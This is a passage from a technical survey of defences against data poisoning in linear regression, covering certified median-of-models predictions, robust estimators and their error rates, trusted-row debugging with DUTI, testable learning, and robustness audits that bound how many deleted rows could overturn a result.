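The smaller error requires certified fourth moments and bounded eighth moments. Bounded third moments in every direction and bounded fourth moments of each feature are enough for the larger one. Lower bounds for statistical query algorithms suggest that both powers of k are necessary. Even with isotropic normal features, an efficient algorithm probably needs about k² rows to achieve any small error, although an exhaustive search needs only about k/ε².

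For correlated data, this is a large improvement over the trimmed inner product, whose error grows with √k. But the guarantee still treats κ as a constant, and a complete set of one-hot columns makes κ infinite.

### Certificates without any assumption about the data

Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks*, object to all guarantees that assume something about the data's distribution, because such guarantees are worthless if the assumption is false. They certify individual predictions instead. The idea comes from *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020), which defends classifiers by training many of them on separate parts of the data and combining their predictions by vote.

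For regression, the analyst divides the table into T parts, with T odd, using a fixed rule that assigns each row by its own contents. He trains one model on each part and predicts the median of their outputs. Adding or deleting a row changes only one part and therefore only one model. Suppose that A of the T models predict a value no higher than some limit. The median then stays at or below the limit as long as the attacker adds or deletes at most

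$$R=A-\frac{T+1}{2}$$

rows. If 90 of 101 models value a house at no more than $300,000, the company can be sure that no 39 poisoned rows could push its valuation above that figure. This holds for any data and any type of model whose training always gives the same result on the same rows.

The formula assumes that one poisoned row gives the attacker complete control of a model. Hammoudeh and Lowd get a larger certificate when they can show that each model withstands several changes. If it takes three changes to push any of the 90 models above the limit, the certificate rises from 39 rows to 119. They also certify predictions based on the median response of the most similar training rows.

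In experiments, they could guarantee the accuracy of up to 50% of test predictions when the attacker changed 1% of the training set, and up to 30% when the attacker changed 4%. Part of the evaluation considered only attackers who delete rows, because few models come with a guarantee against added rows.

The drawback is that each model trains on few rows. If one row is enough to control a model, certifying m changes takes at least 2m + 1 models, even when all of them agree. Withstanding changes to 1% of the table therefore limits each model to 50 rows, however large the table is, and withstanding changes to 4% limits it to 12. Fifty rows are too few to determine 275 weights without a strong penalty.

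To certify against 100 staged loans, the broker's lender needs 201 models, each trained on about 50 loans. Their predictions for an applicant at x = 3 would scatter around the true loss of 10% with a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points. All 201 predictions must lie above the limit, so the lender could certify only that the predicted loss stays above about −2%, which is not useful because a loss cannot be negative.

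A certificate also limits only how far poison can move a prediction, so an inaccurate prediction can have a large certificate. If a company spreads 14 thatched houses over 101 parts of its training data, at least 87 of the 101 models are trained without any thatched houses. With a ridge penalty, those models give thatch a weight of zero, so the median prediction does not account for thatch. The attack on the thatch premium then fails, but the company undervalues every thatched house.

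### Where the best rates stand

For normal features with unknown covariances, efficient methods reach an error of σε ln(1/ε) if the table has about d²/ε² rows. Anderson and colleagues cite evidence that no efficient algorithm can remove the logarithm. Adil and colleagues' May 2026 result is the best so far for fast algorithms that only need a number of rows proportional to d. For heavier tails, the rates of Bakshi and Prasad are optimal, but their method is too slow for most real tables.

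In the table below, the attacker can write whole rows of the training data unless otherwise noted in the first column. "Polynomial" means the running time grows like a fixed power of the size of the training data.

| Method | Assumption about clean data | Error from poison, in units of σ | At ε = 1% | Rows | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORRENT (responses only) | Sub-Gaussian features; ε below 1/65 if normal | None if clean rows fit exactly | 0 | d ln d | One OLS fit per round |
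| Norman and colleagues (responses only, data unseen) | Bounded, centred features; covariance may be singular | Goes to zero as n grows | 0 in the limit | Grows with 1/(1 − ε)² | One pass through the table |
| Diakonikolas, Kong and Stewart | Normal features, known covariances | ε ln(1/ε) | 0.05 | d/ε² | Polynomial |
| Diakonikolas, Kong and Stewart | Normal features, unknown covariances | ε ln(1/ε) | 0.05 | d²/ε² | Polynomial |
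| Adil and colleagues | Normal features, εκ below a constant | √(εκ) | 0.32 at κ = 10 | d/ε⁴ | nd√κ/ε |
| Klivans and colleagues | Four certified moments | ε^(1/4) | 0.32 | Polynomial in d | Polynomial |
| Bakshi and Prasad | m certified moments, independent noise | ε^(1−1/m) | 0.03 at m = 4 | (d ln d)^O(m) | n^O(m) |
| Bakshi and Prasad | m certified moments, dependent noise | ε^(1−2/m) | 0.10 at m = 4 | (d ln d)^O(m) | n^O(m) |
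| SEVER | Four moments, independent noise | √ε | 0.10 | d⁵/ε² | One fit and one variance search per round |
| Liu and Novikov | k useful features, bounded κ, third and fourth moments | √ε | 0.10 | k² ln d/ε | Polynomial |
| Liu and Novikov | k useful features, bounded κ, certified fourth and bounded eighth moments | ε^(3/4) | 0.03 | k⁴ ln d/ε³ | Polynomial |
| Hammoudeh and Lowd | None | No error bound; certifies up to (T − 1)/2 changed rows per prediction | Does not apply | Enough to train T separate models | T fits |

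## Whether the assumptions can be checked on data that may be poisoned

Almost every guarantee against poisoning depends on an assumption about the clean rows. The defender cannot check that assumption on the clean rows alone, because he does not know which rows the attacker wrote. Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Provably Auditing Ordinary Least Squares in Low Dimensions*, call the assumptions behind recent robust regression methods "strong, unverifiable", and add that they are unavoidable.

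Checking an assumption about the clean data can require another assumption, which also needs to be checked. To confirm that the clean features are uncorrelated, for example, the defender needs their covariance matrix. To estimate that matrix robustly, the defender must assume something else about the clean rows, such as a bound on their moments.

An attacker can also make a false assumption look true. Suppose two features have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.7 in the clean rows. For every 100 clean rows, the attacker adds five rows at (2.65, −2.65) and five at (−2.65, 2.65). The correlation in the whole table is then zero and the two variances are still equal, so the table passes a test for isotropic features. A scatter plot of the two features would reveal the added rows, but a table with 275 features has 37,675 pairs to plot.

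### Upper limits survive, lower limits do not

If the attacker can only add rows, some properties of the clean rows follow from the whole table. If no value in the table exceeds 10, no clean value does. If the whole table has rank k, the clean rows have rank at most k. The clean rows' average fourth power is at most (1 + γ) times the table's average, because removing rows cannot increase a sum of fourth powers.

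| Premise about the clean rows | Does it hold if the whole table passes? | Can added rows make a true premise look false? |
|---|---|---|
| Values below a fixed limit | Yes | Yes |
| Rank at most k | Yes | Yes |
| Fourth moment below a limit | Yes, with the limit raised by a factor of 1 + γ | Yes |
| Variance above a limit in every direction | No | Hardly |
| Uncorrelated features | No | Yes |

An attacker can make a good table fail any of the first three checks with a single absurd row, so a failure is not informative. Passing one is still informative, because he cannot use these checks to hide a problem.

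Many theorems need an upper and a lower limit together. Hypercontractivity, for instance, limits the ratio of the fourth moment to the square of the variance. In the table of 1,400 houses with 14 thatched roofs, this ratio is 100 for the thatch column, so the theorem tolerates a poisoned share of about 1% if its constant is 1. An attacker who adds 140 thatched houses lowers the ratio to 10. The theorem then seems to tolerate a poisoned share of 10%, just above the attacker's actual share of 9.1%.

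Poisoning distorts medians and quartiles less than means and variances. With γ = 0.1 and a normally distributed feature, the attacker can move the median by at most 0.13 standard deviations and make the distance between the quartiles at most 14% too wide or 11% too narrow. A defender can therefore safely use the median and quartiles to scale such a feature. This fails for rare categories such as thatch, where both quartiles of the column are zero.

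Experiments often avoid this difficulty. For example, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues scaled their data with the mean and standard deviation of the clean training rows, which a real defender would not have. They left the effect of poisoning on scaling to future work.

Heavy tails are hard to rule out even without an attacker, because the average fourth power of the values in a finite table is always finite, even if the distribution they came from has an infinite fourth moment.

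### The poisoning ratio is also an assumption

TRIM and many other defences require the user to specify how many rows to reject. The user can't reliably estimate this number from the data, because any table could be entirely clean. The broker's table, for example, looks like a clean table with a slope of 1.72.

Suppose 1,000 clean rows at x = 1 or x = −1 scatter slightly around a line of slope 1, and an attacker adds 50 rows at (10, −10). Running TRIM with different settings gives:

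| Rows dropped | Poisoned rows left | Fitted slope | Precision left, as a share of clean rows | Underestimate of the scatter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | −0.67 | – | – |
| 40 | 10 | 0 | – | – |
| 49 | 1 | 0.82 | – | – |
| 50 | 0 | 1 | 100% | none |
| 150 | 0 | 1 | 56% | 21% |
| 250 | 0 | 1 | 35% | 34% |
| 450 | 0 | 1 | 13% | 54% |

Finding four fifths of the poisoned points still leaves a fit that shows no relation. Setting the assumed number of poisoned points too high keeps the slope right on average but makes it much less precise. It also makes the data look less noisy than they are, so a lender would set aside too little money for unexpected losses.

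Whether it is safer to overestimate or underestimate the share of poisoned rows depends on the attack. Against conspicuous rows like these, a moderate overestimate is safer. Against the broker, dropping more rows made the slope worse until the lender had discarded a large part of the table. BayesClean doesn't need a preset ratio, but its fixed cutoff is a similar guess about the clean residuals.

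### A few rows the defender can trust

One way to avoid checking suspect data against itself is to verify some rows independently. *Training Set Debugging Using Trusted Items* (Zhang, Zhu and Wright, 2018) introduces DUTI, a method that uses these trusted rows to find wrong responses in the rest of the table. It looks for the smallest set of changes to the responses that would make the retrained model predict the trusted rows well.

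Let δᵢ be the proposed change to response i, and let $f_\delta$ be the model trained on the changed responses. With N training rows and m trusted rows, marked by tildes, DUTI minimises

$$\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m} c_j\big(\tilde y_j-f_\delta(\tilde x_j)\big)^2+\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(y_i+\delta_i-f_\delta(x_i)\big)^2+\frac{\mu}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|\delta_i| .$$

The first term measures the fit to the trusted rows, each with a confidence level $c_j$. The second makes the changed responses consistent with the model, and the third keeps most changes at zero. Zhang and colleagues solve the problem by replacing training with an equation, as the attackers do.

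DUTI starts with a large μ, so that it flags very few rows, and halves μ until it has flagged as many rows as an expert is willing to inspect. It ranks rows flagged earlier as more suspicious, and δᵢ is the suggested correction for row i.

Zhang and colleagues tested it on four kinds of data:

| Data | Training rows | Wrong responses | Trusted rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| German loan applications | 340 | 96 | 40 |
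| Incomes above or below $50,000 | 1,000 | 218 | 40 |
| Handwritten digits | 400 | 133 | 160 |
| Points on a sine curve | 100 | 24 | 3 |

DUTI found the errors more accurately overall than the rival methods on all four problems. On the digits, it suggested the right label for more than half of the mislabeled digits within 200 attempts. For the sine curve, the only regression problem, the researchers had flipped one peak and placed the three trusted points near one side of it. DUTI flagged points across the whole peak, while two simpler methods missed half of them.

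None of these errors came from an attacker trying to evade DUTI. In the loan and income data, the researchers did not know the correct labels, so they trained a classifier on older applicants or on men and counted every label that differed from its prediction as an error.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues later tested DUTI against stealthy poisoning, with trusted rows amounting to about 3% of each training set. It performed well on most datasets but poorly on Boston house prices, where it had eight trusted rows for 13 features, probably too few to show which weights are wrong.

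The number of trusted rows a defender needs depends on the noise and on where the rows lie. In the noise-free example of the thatched houses, one genuine thatched sale is enough to tell whether the premium is $20,000 or $120,000. But a random 3% sample of the 1,400 real sales has only a 34% chance of including a thatched sale.

The broker's lender needs far more trusted data. A random sample of 300 trusted loans would estimate the slope with a standard error of 0.58, about twice the shift that the broker caused. To detect that shift at two standard errors, the lender needs about 5,300 random loans, or about 590 if all are at x = 3. Each loan must have ended, and the lender must be sure that the broker did not arrange it.

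Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that experts usually verify trusted rows at "considerable expense". They also say that DUTI flags correct rows when the model mispredicts trusted rows because the true relation is curved, the training data barely cover the region around those rows, or the model has fitted noise. The version they tested changes only responses and could handle only a few thousand training rows.

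A defender can also use trusted data to judge a table as a whole. *Dimension Agnostic Testing of Survey Data Credibility through the Lens of Regression* (2025) presents SurVerify, which uses fresh samples from the true population to accept or reject survey data for a regression. In the paper's experiments, SurVerify needed fewer fresh samples to reject worse survey data. *Distribution Testing in the Presence of Arbitrarily Dominant Noise with Verification Queries* (2025) studies an analyst who can use queries to learn whether particular rows are trustworthy. It shows how to use a nearly optimal number of queries for simple tasks, such as estimating the bias of a coin, but leaves more general learning tasks open.

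### Where the rows came from

Records of who supplied each row give the defender information that the attacker cannot change by choosing different values. They can also justify a figure for the poisoning ratio. If each of the 59 contributors to the warfarin data had supplied the same number of rows, three dishonest ones would account for about 5% of the table. The defender then judges how many contributors might be dishonest, which is easier than guessing a number of rows.

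Such records also make the broker easy to catch if the lender compares brokers' averages, although no test of single rows can detect him. Each of his 100 staged loans lies one standard deviation below the true line, which is unremarkable for one loan. But the average of 100 honest loans has a standard error of only a tenth of a standard deviation, so his average is ten standard errors too low.

The comparison fails if the broker works through 100 unrelated accounts. It can also wrongly flag an honest broker who screens his clients carefully, since his loans would do better than the model predicts.

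Limiting the rows accepted from each source only helps if the sources are independent. Suppose a factory buys 1,000 sensors in equal numbers from four suppliers and accepts the same number of rows from each sensor. One hijacked sensor supplies 0.1% of the rows, but an attacker who exploits a flaw shared by all of one supplier's sensors could control 25%. The factory should set its limits per supplier.

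### Algorithms that can decline to answer

In testable learning, the algorithm may refuse to produce a model. *Testing distributional assumptions of learning algorithms* (2022) pairs a learning algorithm with a tester. If the features follow the assumed distribution, the tester must accept with probability at least 3/4. On any data that the tester accepts with probability at least 1/4, the learner's error must, with high probability, be close to the lowest possible for its type of model.

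The tester only has to prevent the learner from returning a bad model when the assumption is false, so it does not have to prove that the assumption is true. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) gives the example of classifiers that divide the data with a flat boundary. Efficient algorithms can learn them from normally distributed features even if many labels are wrong, but the same task is intractable for arbitrary features. A testable learner stays efficient by assuming that the features are normally distributed, and it stops if the data do not support that assumption.

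*Testing Noise Assumptions of Learning Algorithms* (Goel, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to assumptions about label errors. It gives an efficient method for flat boundaries, normally distributed features and labels that flip with a probability below one half, which may depend on the features. It also shows that testing can be much harder than learning. If every label flips with probability exactly one half, the labels carry no information and learning is trivial, yet a testable learner needs more than polynomial time.

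These results are for classification, and linear regression with poisoned rows does not seem to have an equivalent. An equivalent algorithm would have to rule out that two large subsets of the table support very different weights, as in the example of the thatched houses.

Refusing to answer also lets an attacker block the company's model updates by adding rows that violate the assumption. *The Power of Iterative Filtering for Supervised Learning with (Heavy) Contamination* (2025) avoids this problem by searching for a well-behaved subset of the data instead of deciding whether the whole dataset is acceptable.

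### How few rows would overturn the result

In a sensitivity audit, an analyst tries to find how many rows they would have to delete to change a conclusion, such as the sign of a weight. Testing every combination is impractical. There are about a billion ways to delete four rows from 400, and checking them all at one second each would take about 33 years.

Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, approximate the answer with derivatives. For a line through the origin, deleting a row with feature value x and residual r changes the slope by about

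$$-\frac{x\,r}{S},$$

where S is the sum of x² over all rows. The analyst ranks the rows by this influence, deletes those at the top and refits once. If the conclusion changes, the refit proves that it was fragile.

One of the studies Broderick and colleagues overturned concerned Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. Oregon had offered places by lottery, and the original researchers surveyed about 23,000 entrants a year later. They estimated that winning led to a 2.9 percentage point increase (standard error 0.5) in the share who said their health was not poor. Deleting 156 people, 0.67% of the sample, changed the estimate to −0.1. Deleting 224 changed it to −0.9, which was statistically significant.

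Removing outliers beforehand does not necessarily help. In a study of cash transfers in Mexico, the original researchers had removed households with very high consumption, but deleting three more households still made the estimated effect on ineligible neighbours statistically insignificant.

This method can prove that a result is fragile but not that it is robust, because a smaller set of rows might exist. Some users overlooked this limit. For example, a study of incarceration in the American South reported that at least 19% of its 504 rows would have to be removed to change its result. In *Towards Practical Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression*, Freund and Hopkins (2023) used a commercial optimisation program and found that removing less than 6% was enough. Moitra and Rohatgi proved that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, the time needed to find the exact size of the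 smallest such set must grow exponentially with the number of features.

### Why a fragile result does not prove poisoning

Regression estimates from clean data can be just as sensitive to a small share of the points. If the feature and losses in the lender's 10,000 clean loans are normally distributed, deleting the 100 loans that most push the slope in one direction moves it by about 0.4, four times its standard error. Deleting 10,000 of a million loans still moves it by about 0.4. Broderick and colleagues show that this sensitivity occurs even when the model is correct and there are no outliers, provided the effect is small compared with the noise.

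Freund and Hopkins give two further explanations for a small influential set. The sample may differ slightly from the population, or the effect may be real but confined to a small group. The premium for thatch depends entirely on 14 houses, so deleting them removes the premium whether or not anyone has tampered with the table.

The influential rows may not be the poisoned ones. In the broker's table, the 100 loans whose deletion would raise the slope most are nearly all honest, because more than 100 honest loans each lower the slope more than any staged loan does. A stable result can also be wrong. If the attacker wrote 10% of the rows, deleting 1% of them may change little.

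### An audit that limits the damage

Audits can still protect against poisoning when the attacker only adds rows. If the attacker has added k rows, deleting them gives the clean fit, so the clean fit is among those that an audit of k deletions considers. If no deletion of k rows moves a weight by more than some amount, the attacker cannot have moved it by more than that amount either. This argument needs no assumption about the clean rows, so it does not require checking one on data that may be poisoned.

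A check on data that may be poisoned needs a proven limit on the effect of every possible deletion of rows. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2024) calculate such limits in *Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression* for tables with up to about 30,000 rows and 1,000 features. The limits hold for any data, but they are close to the true values only when the data are reasonably well behaved. A special version of the algorithm handles one-hot columns, where deleting a few rows can remove a whole category.

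Rubinstein and Hopkins applied their method to a study of whether democracies report economic growth more accurately than dictatorships, with 3,895 rows and 209 features. Earlier methods had found 110 rows whose deletion reverses the study's result. Rubinstein and Hopkins proved that reversing it requires deleting at least 29 rows. Anyone who had added 28 or fewer rows therefore could not have changed the sign of the estimate.

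For the broker's lender, an exact audit of 100 deletions would place the clean slope between roughly 1.3 and 2.1. That range contains the true value of 2 and limits the error in the predicted loss at x = 3 to about 1.2 percentage points. This limit is fairly close to the broker's actual gain of 0.83 points, but the range is too wide to show that anything is wrong.

The argument does not cover an attacker who alters or replaces existing rows, because deleting the altered rows does not restore the originals. The lender also has to decide how many rows, k, someone could have added. He can run the audit for many values of k to see how quickly the possible damage grows, but he can judge which value is realistic only from what he knows about his suppliers.
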